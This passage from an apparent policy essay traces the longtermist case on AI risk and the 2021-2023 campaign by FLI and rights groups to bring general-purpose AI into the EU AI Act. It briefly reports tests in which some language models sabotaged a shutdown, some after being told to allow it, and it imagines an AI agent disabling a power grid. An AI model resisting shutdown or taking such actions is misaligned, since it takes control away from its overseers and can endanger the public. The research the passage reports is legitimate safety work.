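Greaves and MacAskill defend a more exact claim, which they call strong longtermism. It concerns today's most important decisions, such as how a society should spend money that could go to anything. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, which begins about a century from now, and does much more good there than in the near future. They think the available long-term benefits are many times larger than the near-term ones, not that the near-term ones are small.

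Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark. Bednets prevent malaria and save a life at a cost of around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The value of the alternatives depends on how many people are expected to live in the future, so they use three estimates of that number. The highest allows for space settlement and conscious software, and the lowest excludes both.

| What $100 buys, in lives or their equivalent | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
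|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction by pandemic | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only spending on AI safety beats bednets in every column, but its figures have the weakest support. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas for AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. They consider both assumptions cautious, but acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

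If only people alive today count, the same assumptions favour bednets. Each $100 spent on AI safety then saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what bednets achieve. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the figure would be 0.08, three times what bednets achieve. So a person can favour spending on AI safety without being a longtermist, but the choice then depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

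The philosopher David Thorstad suggests in *The scope of longtermism* (2021) that longtermism may hold for fewer decisions than its supporters suppose. Harris's *Summary* of another Thorstad paper explains that high risk can weaken the case for reducing it, because humanity would be less likely to survive long enough to enjoy a vast future.

### Extinction, lesser catastrophe and misuse

Critics often treat several different fears as one. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent world dictatorship would qualify even if billions of people lived under it, but a pandemic that killed a billion people would not if civilisation recovered.

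Misuse and misalignment differ in what causes the harm. In misuse, someone deliberately makes a system do harm, whereas a misaligned system does harm that nobody asked for. Either can lead to disasters of very different sizes, as these hypothetical cases show.

| | Severe, but people recover | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen that kills millions | A dictator uses AI police and soldiers to make rebellion impossible |
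| Misalignment | An AI agent shuts down a country's power grid before its operators stop it | A superhuman system takes over and people never regain control |

These cases need different laws. Checking who may use a model could stop the terrorists, but not a system that misbehaves when its legitimate owner uses it. Someone can also support preventing a pathogen from killing millions without holding any view about people who will live a million years from now.

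In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) focused on extinction because it is a fairly concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid. They did not think the AI of 2020 could cause it. They also listed fairness, accountability and transparency as present problems that could become matters of survival once AI had much more influence, so the study of catastrophe can include the concerns of a group like AlgorithmWatch.

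### Institutions and money

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became the field's best-known academic centre before it closed in 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the founding Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn also helped found FLI in 2014, with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016.

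Rich technology entrepreneurs paid for much of this work. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants in 2015. In 2021 FLI announced a €20 million programme to reduce existential risk, according to its first two EU staff, Brakel and Uuk, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session.

The most important funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which distributed the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Greaves and MacAskill described it as the only major foundation with a key focus on the safety and governance of superhuman AI, and put its spending on this work at under $30 million a year. That was a small sum for a problem that might threaten everyone, but a large one by the standards of campaign groups like AlgorithmWatch, which had turned to crowdfunding to investigate SCHUFA.

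### Surveys, forecasts and tests

The community had no past extinctions to study, so it relied heavily on judgment. The philosopher Toby Ord, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Most of that risk came from AI, at one in ten, while nuclear war and climate change each contributed about one in 1,000. Ord offered these figures as rough orders of magnitude.

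In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed the 1,634 researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference the year before, and 352 answered. Taken together, they gave a 50 percent chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Almost half wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority, and 12 percent wanted a lower one.

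These figures depended heavily on the wording of the question, as in Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment. When respondents were asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which should be nearly the same thing, they gave a 50 percent chance only after 122 years. The survey does show that concern about catastrophe had spread beyond a few philosophers, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

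Forecasting tournaments add a check, because organisers can score participants on questions that resolve soon. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10 percent chance, about ten should happen. But forecasters who do well on elections or oil prices may not do well on events without precedent. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with an excellent record gave 0.38 percent. Months of argument between the groups did little to close the gap.

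Tests of AI systems provided the most direct evidence, but before 2021 they mainly showed what models could do in games, image recognition and language, and exposed faults like the circling boat's. Researchers can now test parts of the argument directly. METR, an American non-profit, reported in March 2025 that the length of the software tasks that AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace has quickened since. Also in 2025, Palisade Research, another American non-profit, gave language models maths problems and, while they were working, told them that their computer was about to shut down. Some sabotaged the shutdown, in a few cases even after being told to allow it.

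The behaviour resembles what Bostrom predicted, but the cause is less clear. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a similar case in 2025, the model stopped resisting once they specified that the shutdown took priority over the task, so it may have misinterpreted its instructions. Even so, the debate about correction now concerns the behaviour of real systems, and by 2026 developers were also reporting incidents outside staged tests.

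### Why EU law seemed unimportant, and why some changed their minds

Until about 2021, few people in effective altruism worked on Europe. Before Britain left the EU, Torges, then at the Effective Altruism Foundation, observed that the community had focused mainly on the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers were. He thought the best reason to work on European policy was personal fit, since many American government jobs are closed to foreigners. One commenter thought Europe's "gusto for regulation" was a better reason, but did not think it made the EU more important than the United States or China.

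The figures supported the doubters. *Argument against impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, cited a list of the 30 best-funded AI start-ups. Sixteen were American, nine Chinese and three British, and none were in the EU. If the most dangerous systems came from elsewhere, a law in Brussels might have no effect on them. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* (2022) collected further objections, not all of which its author shared:

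- Powerful AI might arrive before a slow-moving law took effect.
- Military projects would be beyond the EU's reach.
- Rules might slow American companies more than Chinese ones.
- Explaining the power of advanced AI to politicians might encourage them to race for it.

The last of these was part of a wider reluctance to approach governments at all. *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care about it?* (2021) explained that "we barely know what good AI policy looks like", and that the community preferred to wait until it knew.

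The main counterargument was the Brussels effect, legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies may find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. Microsoft, for example, extended GDPR rights to customers worldwide. Other governments may also copy the law.

*EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* argued that whether this would work for AI depended on how the technology developed. If companies improved their products gradually, they would accept European rules to keep their European customers. If a few companies or governments were racing for a decisive breakthrough, the winner could ignore Europe. Whether people favoured hiring in Brussels therefore came to depend on how fast they expected AI to progress.

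The GDPR is also weaker evidence than it looks that the EU's AI rules will spread beyond Europe. An AI developer is unlikely to train a second model just for Europe, so rules on training could spread. Rules on how people may use a model are easier to confine to one market, and a company can release a product late in Europe or not at all. By 2025, Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* treated this as an open question.

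The Commission's proposal of April 2021 made engagement more urgent. EU laws of this size rarely change much once they pass, so *What is the EU AI Act* argued that the choice was to engage "now or never". It also argued that new supervisory bodies could practise on ordinary AI before they had to deal with anything more dangerous, and it welcomed a requirement that high-risk systems have limits the systems themselves cannot override. The field also had plenty of room for newcomers. *Should you work in the European Union* estimated that the equivalent of about five people from effective altruism were working full-time on EU AI governance. FLI hired its first two EU staff in 2021.

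Those who did engage complained that every definition in the proposal assumed an AI system was specialised, as *What is the EU AI Act* pointed out. Small changes to the wording, however, would let the Commission regulate general systems with many uses.

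## The joint campaign to bring general-purpose AI into the Act, 2021 to 2022

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider had in mind. A language model that could write advertisements, answer customers or rank job applicants had no single intended purpose, so its developer could sell it without taking on the high-risk duties. If another company built the model into hiring software, that company had to meet all the requirements itself.

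*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes Council minutes showing that the Commission initially saw no need even to define general-purpose models, "as only high-risk use is regulated". Schyns wrote it for Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU law.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised the problem in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August. A reader's summary, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, lists the paper's three main recommendations: to account for the full and future risks of AI, to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights and to boost innovation in Europe. Under the first, FLI described bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that often wrote sentences linking Muslims to shootings, bombs and murder. FLI's Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act.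 It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that other organisations also raised the problem during the public consultation that August.

### The Council's drafts

Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, made the gap explicit in its draft of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The draft added Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. Anyone who built such a system into a product with a regulated purpose would become the provider, even if they had not modified the system. Uuk now describes this draft as the earliest hint that the Act's structure had a gap. The draft did at least put general-purpose AI into the text, where opponents could try to amend the provision.

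France held the presidency next and deleted Article 52a. Its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced it with Articles 4a to 4c. These covered any general-purpose system that people might use as a high-risk system or as part of one. The developer would have to:

- manage the system's risks
- check the quality of its data
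- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years
- give users instructions and information about the system's limits
- make the system accurate, robust and secure
- help companies that build high-risk products on it to comply.

To deal with the missing purpose, the French drafters required developers to read "intended purpose" in these rules as any possible high-risk use. The developer of a language model would therefore have to consider what might happen if someone used it to rank job applicants, even if the developer had never advertised it for that. But developers would check their own compliance, and the high-risk requirements on keeping logs and on human oversight would not apply.

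There were also two large exceptions. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt, and under Article 4c, so was any developer that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the developer had good reason to expect misuse. A developer that learned of a statistically significant trend of misuse had to act against it. Still, a company could initially avoid most of its duties by adding a sentence to its instructions, and an authority would then have to show that the exclusion was invalid.

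Some national governments welcomed the French plan, while others wanted the Act not to cover general-purpose AI at all, according to minutes Schyns obtained of a meeting on 17 May. The Czech presidency, which followed, reached a compromise by postponing the decision. The Council of the EU's final text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), would apply certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only after an implementing act had specified how. An implementing act is a detailed measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of national governments. This one would follow a consultation and an impact assessment, and Schyns expected the delay to last at least a year and a half. Ministers adopted the text on 6 December 2022.

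| Draft | Developer of a general-purpose system | Company that builds it into a high-risk product |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No specific duties | All high-risk requirements |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | Explicitly exempt | All high-risk requirements, even if it does not modify the system |
| French presidency, May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements, unless it is small or excludes high-risk uses | All high-risk requirements, with the developer's help |
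| Council position, December 2022 | Some high-risk requirements, once an implementing act specifies them | All high-risk requirements, with details of the developer's help left for later |

### FLI in Brussels

FLI opened a small Brussels office in mid-2021. Brakel and Uuk said on the Effective Altruism Forum that by January 2022 its staff had contacted officials in Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, among others.

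On 21 March 2022, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, spoke by video link at a hearing in the European Parliament. Jones (2022) reports in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* that Tegmark asked for general-purpose systems to meet Article 15 of the draft, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. He objected that the Slovenian exemption would shift liability from American and Chinese developers to the European companies that used their systems. According to Science Times' *Artificial Intelligence Act in Europe Have Fails to Consider Powerful AI Systems* (2022), he compared these companies to an aircraft maker that buys an engine it isn't allowed to inspect. Politicians could accept this argument about fairness to European business without believing in a machine takeover.

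Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, offered another comparison, to a chemical company, which can be liable for a chemical even if it does not know what its customers will do with it. Stuart Russell argued that it made sense to assess accuracy and fairness at the source, instead of at many smaller European companies.

Jones also presents Sarah Chander of EDRi as agreeing with Russell. But in the words Jones quotes, Chander asked for duties on deployers, including a fundamental rights impact assessment before each use of a high-risk system. Russell wanted to move responsibility towards the developer, while Chander wanted to make sure the organisation using a system could not escape it. A law could do both, but Chander's proposal would have done little about general-purpose models themselves.

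The Future of Life Institute's written proposals were more demanding than Tegmark's request. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) called for Article 15 to apply in full and for the other high-risk requirements to apply "to the fullest extent possible". Developers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks and have an outside body check their compliance before they sold a system. The institute defined a general-purpose system by what it could do, whereas the French draft defined it by what its provider intended it to do. The difference matters because developers do not always know what their systems can do. GPT-3, for example, had unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs.

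The same document shows that FLI was already looking for common ground with the accountability side. FLI cited AlgorithmWatch to support greater transparency and the European consumer organisation BEUC to support letting the Commission add new high-risk areas. It also proposed protection for whistleblowers and linked to an article about Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

### One flawed model in 300 products

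The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took much of its case from ALLAI, as FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) acknowledges. The argument concerns the value chain, the series of companies between a model's developer and the people its products affect.

Suppose a language model gives lower ratings to texts by people with Muslim names, and 300 companies build it into their products. Forty of these products are high-risk, such as hiring tools. The other 260 write news summaries, teaching materials or customer emails. Under the Commission's proposal, only the 40 companies with high-risk products have to test for bias. If each test costs €50,000 and has a one in ten chance of revealing the fault, those companies spend €2 million and about four of them find it. Unless those four tell the other companies, the fault remains in about 36 high-risk products and all 260 of the rest.

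A company that finds the fault can block some of the model's answers or change supplier, but it usually cannot retrain a model that it reaches over the internet. The developer knows how it trained the model, and can improve nearly all of the products by correcting it once. Even if a thorough test costs the developer €1 million, that is half of what the 40 companies spent, and the makers of the other 260 products benefit too.

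A rejected applicant is likely to complain about the employer or the maker of the hiring tool. The toolmaker might try to recover its losses from the developer, but a start-up has little power to negotiate over liability with Google or Microsoft. ALLAI complained that the proposal would make companies like the toolmaker fully responsible for the harm without giving them a way to seek redress.

However, some faults arise only further down the chain. If an employer adapts the model using its own past hiring decisions, and those decisions favoured men, no test of the original model will reveal the problem. A correction to the original model also won't reach copies that other companies have already downloaded. The argument therefore supports adding duties for developers while keeping those for product makers and deployers.

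### The letter of 25 October 2022

Cooperation between the two communities began before the letter. In May 2022, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of FLI wrote a joint article for the news site Euractiv, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*. It opened with a language model that Meta had just released to researchers, and that Meta admitted was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes.

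In October, ten organisations wrote to the members of the European Parliament. Eight worked on digital rights or civil liberties: EDRi, Access Now, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Bits of Freedom from the Netherlands, Panoptykon from Poland, Homo Digitalis from Greece and Electronic Frontier Norway. The other two were FLI and The Future Society. AlgorithmWatch did not sign.

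In their *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), the ten asked that providers of general-purpose systems fulfil every requirement in the draft Act's chapter on high-risk systems, regardless of how they made their systems available. They gave several reasons:

- Only a handful of companies provided these systems, and they had huge computing power and employed the world's best AI researchers.
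- A single system could be the foundation for several hundred applications, and a fault in it would be present in all of them.
- The companies and authorities using a system generally had no control over the underlying model. Even with control, they were unlikely to be able to make sense of the vast amount of data.
- They also did not know what design choices the developer had made, although those choices could make a system safer or less safe.
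- Good rules for these systems would provide legal certainty and close loopholes.

The signatories did not want to let deployers "off the hook". They thought deployers were best placed to arrange human oversight, keep logs and run extra tests for a particular use, especially one the developer could not have foreseen. This is slightly at odds with the demand that developers meet every requirement, since the requirements include human oversight and logging. A developer can build in tools for oversight, but it cannot decide which employee should review a rejected loan application at a bank it has never dealt with.

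In March, FLI had wanted only Article 15 to apply in full. The letter went further, but it did not repeat FLI's demand for an outside assessment.

Its examples of harm were systems that had spread extremist content, encouraged self-harm, shown anti-Muslim bias and revealed personal data. Extinction and loss of control did not appear. The privacy example referred to Scatter Lab, a South Korean company that had been fined over its chatbot. FLI had written in May that a chatbot based on GPT-3 told a person to commit suicide, but the self-harm example was weaker than this sounds because the person was an invented patient in a test by the health company Nabla.

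FLI probably supplied much of the letter's draft. It published the letter, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). The letter's definition of a general-purpose system came from a paper that Uuk had co-written, and FLI had used all four kinds of harm in its own paper that May. Since August 2021, FLI had also been citing present harms when it made its case to European politicians. The evidence therefore suggests that the eight rights groups did not persuade it to leave out extinction.

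### The companies' objections

In April 2022, Google vice-president Marian Croak told a Google-sponsored conference that general-purpose models should not have to comply with the high-risk rules. In July, Google wrote to the Commission that some of these rules "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, and that a company could not comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. Schyns, who collected these statements, also describes an informal paper in which the US government called such duties very burdensome.

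Ten trade associations joined in with a statement led by BSA, a software industry group. They argued that covering tools with mostly low-risk uses would weaken the Act's focus on risk and hurt open-source development (BSA, 2022). One signatory, Allied for Startups, had Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta among its sponsors. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because without duties for developers the cost of compliance would fall on smaller companies.

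Microsoft's objection is partly right. An error rate of 2 percent may be harmless in a tool that recommends films and intolerable in one that accuses people of benefit fraud, so a developer cannot say whether a model is accurate enough without knowing how it will be used. But Microsoft overstated the problem when it said that a company could not comply with *any* requirement. A developer can document its training data, protect a model against attack and test for known biases without knowing who will use it. The objection is a stronger argument against copying the high-risk rules in full, as the ten organisations wanted, than against giving developers duties of their own.

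Industry had better access to politicians. Members of the Parliament had declared 1,012 lobby meetings on AI by mid-January 2023, and Schyns found that companies and trade associations accounted for 56 percent of them. Google had 28 meetings, EDRi 11 and AlgorithmWatch nine. These figures cover AI in general, and they are incomplete because most members did not have to declare their meetings.

It is harder to show that lobbying produced the Council's postponement. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, had called for an impact assessment and a full consultation on general-purpose AI, and the governments decided on both. But they were divided anyway, and nobody had yet worked out how requirements written for hiring tools would apply to a language model. The companies' influence is also hard to measure because the Council negotiates in private.

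The positions of industry and campaigners also overlapped in the Parliament's amendments. The Greens and the Left wanted to classify any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. Renew, the liberal group, proposed that developers comply only with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Schyns connects Renew's approach to the technology companies' arguments, but Tegmark had requested the same approach in March.

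Politico profiled FLI in November 2022. According to NEWS.am's retelling of the article, Politico reported that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act and that Google and Microsoft were on the losing side. It was premature to say the companies had lost, because a few weeks later the governments postponed the duties, which Schyns called a win for the technology companies. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative Axel Voss, described FLI's staff as pragmatic and expert, if "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". Politico also reported FLI's links to effective altruism and to rich technology donors, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin. Some people worried that FLI would distract from more pressing problems.

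### A shared demand, and partly a shared aim

FLI was open about its larger purpose. Brakel and Uuk had told the Effective Altruism Forum that FLI's two priorities in Europe were to reduce the "(existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" and to regulate autonomous weapons. EDRi and Access Now, as in their 2021 statement, mainly wanted to protect people's rights against systems already in use.

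Mark Brakel, FLI's director of European policy, gave Politico a reason to take FLI's examples seriously, even if FLI chose them to persuade politicians. He called plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule the autopilot "AI safety failures today", and expected that the harm might get worse as systems became more powerful. On this view, a company that cannot stop its model from insulting Muslims is unlikely to control a much more capable one. But the two problems may need different solutions, because a developer could remove the bias and still not know whether the model would resist correction.

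Both sides shared one aim, which was to make the companies with the most control over a model answer for it. This shared aim made the campaign more than a tactical bargain, and it appealed to people with no connection to effective altruism. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* called the omission of general-purpose AI a major loophole for some of the world's most powerful companies, and AI Now and Gebru's institute joined the campaign in 2023.

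The signatories would have disagreed about which models mattered most. A modest language model that a city uses to sort benefit claims could seriously harm people whose claims it sorts wrongly, but would hardly concern someone worried about extinction. A far more powerful model might help someone design a pathogen yet show no measurable bias, leaving the accountability side with no victim to point to. The letter covered both models because it asked for every requirement to apply to every general-purpose system. The signatories would have to choose which models to prioritize only if lawmakers offered less than that.

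## Do warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harm? The dispute from 2023

In October 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined eight digital rights groups in asking the European Parliament to regulate general-purpose AI. Five months later FLI was in a public argument with leading accountability researchers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 22 March FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

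The signatories feared propaganda, the automation of jobs and the "loss of control of our civilization". They also wanted independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI and watermarks to identify synthetic content, all of which accountability groups could have supported.

### The replies to the pause letter

The letter's first citation was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter within days. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking,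 but called its "powerful digital minds" imaginary, according to Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied the same day. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power deeply concerning, and said that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

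AlgorithmWatch refused to support the letter. Matthias Spielkamp said that "horror scenarios" distracted people from dangers that needed immediate attention, and Angela Müller, its head of policy, thought a pause would only strengthen the companies' monopoly on defining ethical AI. AlgorithmWatch instead backed recommendations by Gebru, the AI Now Institute and others that rules for general-purpose AI should begin at the development stage and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility through a legal disclaimer. FLI also wanted duties on developers, so the two organisations made similar demands of the AI Act even though they disagreed sharply about the danger.

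The letter's signatories were also less united than they looked. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and heard from 37. Almost none had signed in the hope of an actual pause, and a large majority did not foresee the letter's apocalyptic scenario. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Many were worried about misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power. The sample was small and self-selected, but it is enough to show that signing the letter was poor evidence that someone expected extinction.

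### The extinction statement reaches Brussels

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The press release added that society must also address the harms people were already experiencing, but the statement did not mention them.

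In an editorial, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to the summary in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, they argued that such talk encouraged nations to race each other and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, sets out to answer the editorial.

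On 13 September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read out the other side's whole sentence on extinction to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She then called for the quick adoption of the AI Act and for an international panel on AI, similar to the one on climate change. She did not propose a rule specifically against extinction, but the speech still alarmed some people in Brussels. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from a think tank there, expressed relief that the agreed Act did not mention extinction.

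### Is advanced AI inevitable?

AlgorithmWatch developed its objections more fully in the position paper of September 2025. Loi and colleagues first object to technological determinism, the assumption that a technology will arrive whatever people decide. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive abilities like a person's. They also quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argue that current trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. Loi and colleagues argue that once people take AGI for granted, they stop asking which systems society wants and who should develop them, and ask only how to make the coming system share human values.

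This describes some AI companies better than it describes their critics. FLI tried to stop a development with its pause letter, and in September 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be safe and strong public support for building it. The call has 134,015 signatories, who would have had little reason to sign if they thought superintelligence was inevitable. The argument about catastrophe also requires only a realistic chance that such systems will arrive, and the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is evidence of one.

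Loi and colleagues have a stronger argument about funding. They note that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that OpenAI launched grants in 2023 for research on aligning superhuman AI. Such research may be useful if someone builds superhuman AI, but it gives the public no say in whether anyone should build it.

### Probabilities without frequencies

Loi and colleagues criticize expected-value calculations, as well as the surveys of AI scientists, for false precision. They think the calculations make speculation look scientific, and that the apparent clarity appeals to politicians.

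However, governments routinely use subjective probabilities. An official deciding how high to build a flood barrier has to consider floods worse than any on record, and nobody can observe how often a new reactor design fails before it is built. CEPS, which strongly opposes longtermism, also says that policymakers must estimate how likely different outcomes are. Officials who refuse to state a probability still have to make a judgment, because if they decide to do nothing, they are assuming that the danger is small or that nobody can reduce it.

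The imprecision matters for some decisions and not for others. Suppose a safety rule costs €50 million a year and is meant to prevent an accident that would cause €100 billion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by at least one in 2,000. If experts' estimates of the reduction range from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the experts should all support the rule despite their tenfold disagreement. If the estimates range from one in 100 to one in 100,000, the calculation does not settle whether to adopt the rule, and presenting an average as the answer would be false precision. Estimates of extinction risk vary widely enough for this to be a serious problem, especially when someone multiplies them by trillions of future lives.

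By 2026, some of the predicted risks had also appeared in real incidents, so regulators no longer had to rely entirely on opinion to judge whether AI systems might act against their operators' wishes. But small failures mainly show how often small failures happen. Estimating the chance of a permanent loss of control still requires assumptions about how such failures would grow, and no incident so far provides a basis for them.

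The paper also makes a less familiar criticism of these calculations. Human rights violations might weaken democracy, a weaker democracy might cooperate less well with other countries, and the world might then fail to deal with a threat to its survival. Loi and colleagues consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because a long causal chain is hard to model, but acknowledge that this needs testing.

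Some researchers on existential risk had already considered such chains. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. The pause letter cited it, but Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who co-wrote the paper, objected to how FLI had used her work, arguing that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to exacerbate those risks. FLI knew of the research but had built its campaign around the most powerful models, which supports part of AlgorithmWatch's suspicion.

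### Is preventing extinction a neutral aim?

Loi and colleagues argue that preventing human extinction is not a politically neutral aim, even though nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. An expected-value calculation can easily include a trillion future lives, but it has no obvious place for dignity or justice. Many people think rights limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever the benefits to others. The calculation instead treats a violation of those rights as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

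CEPS also objects that longtermists discount future costs and benefits at a rate of zero, so that the enormous number of future people outweighs everything else. Governments normally use a positive rate. At 3 percent a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of the same benefit today. One answer is that the reasons for discounting money, such as inflation and the return on other investments, do not make a person's life worth less because it begins later. A longtermist can also allow for the chance that a benefit will never arrive.

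Concern about an AI catastrophe does not depend on settling this, because a large enough danger to people alive today justifies acting. The pause letter did not mention distant generations. It argued that decisions about powerful AI systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is close to AlgorithmWatch's view of democracy. Another argument is that a company that exposes everyone to a risk of death without their consent threatens their right to life.

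This reply does not refute AlgorithmWatch's point about method. Suppose a government could slightly reduce the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic by recording every chatbot conversation. Someone who considers only expected deaths might approve. Someone who starts from rights would ask whether the recording was necessary, whether a less intrusive measure would work and whether the people affected could challenge it. European courts weigh privacy against public safety, as the Dutch judges did in the SyRI case, but they do not approve a measure solely because it is expected to prevent many deaths.

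### Who benefits from talk of extinction?

Loi and colleagues consider extinction a convenient worry for an AI company, because the company's profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. In the meantime, they argue, safety research lets the company look responsible while it avoids accountability for more immediate harm.

They also describe how effective altruists gained influence in Washington. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The movement thus had access to a powerful politician, but the paper does not show that Katz changed any of Heinrich's decisions.

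*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* points out that industries such as tobacco and energy more often play down the dangers of their products than exaggerate them. Risto Uuk, one of its authors, works for FLI and so is not neutral, but the history of the AI Act supports the point. In 2022 Google and Microsoft opposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, while FLI campaigned for them. Frightening politicians would be a risky strategy for a company that wanted to avoid regulation. People's motives for warning of a danger also do not show whether it is real, and many of the scientists who signed the extinction statement had no AI company to protect.

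Still, signing the statement committed an executive to very little, because it named no rule, deadline or authority. Marian Croak, the Google vice-president who had opposed the high-risk rules for general-purpose models, was among the signatories. Support for a binding law that costs the company money would be better evidence of sincerity than a signature.

### Could one view override the other?

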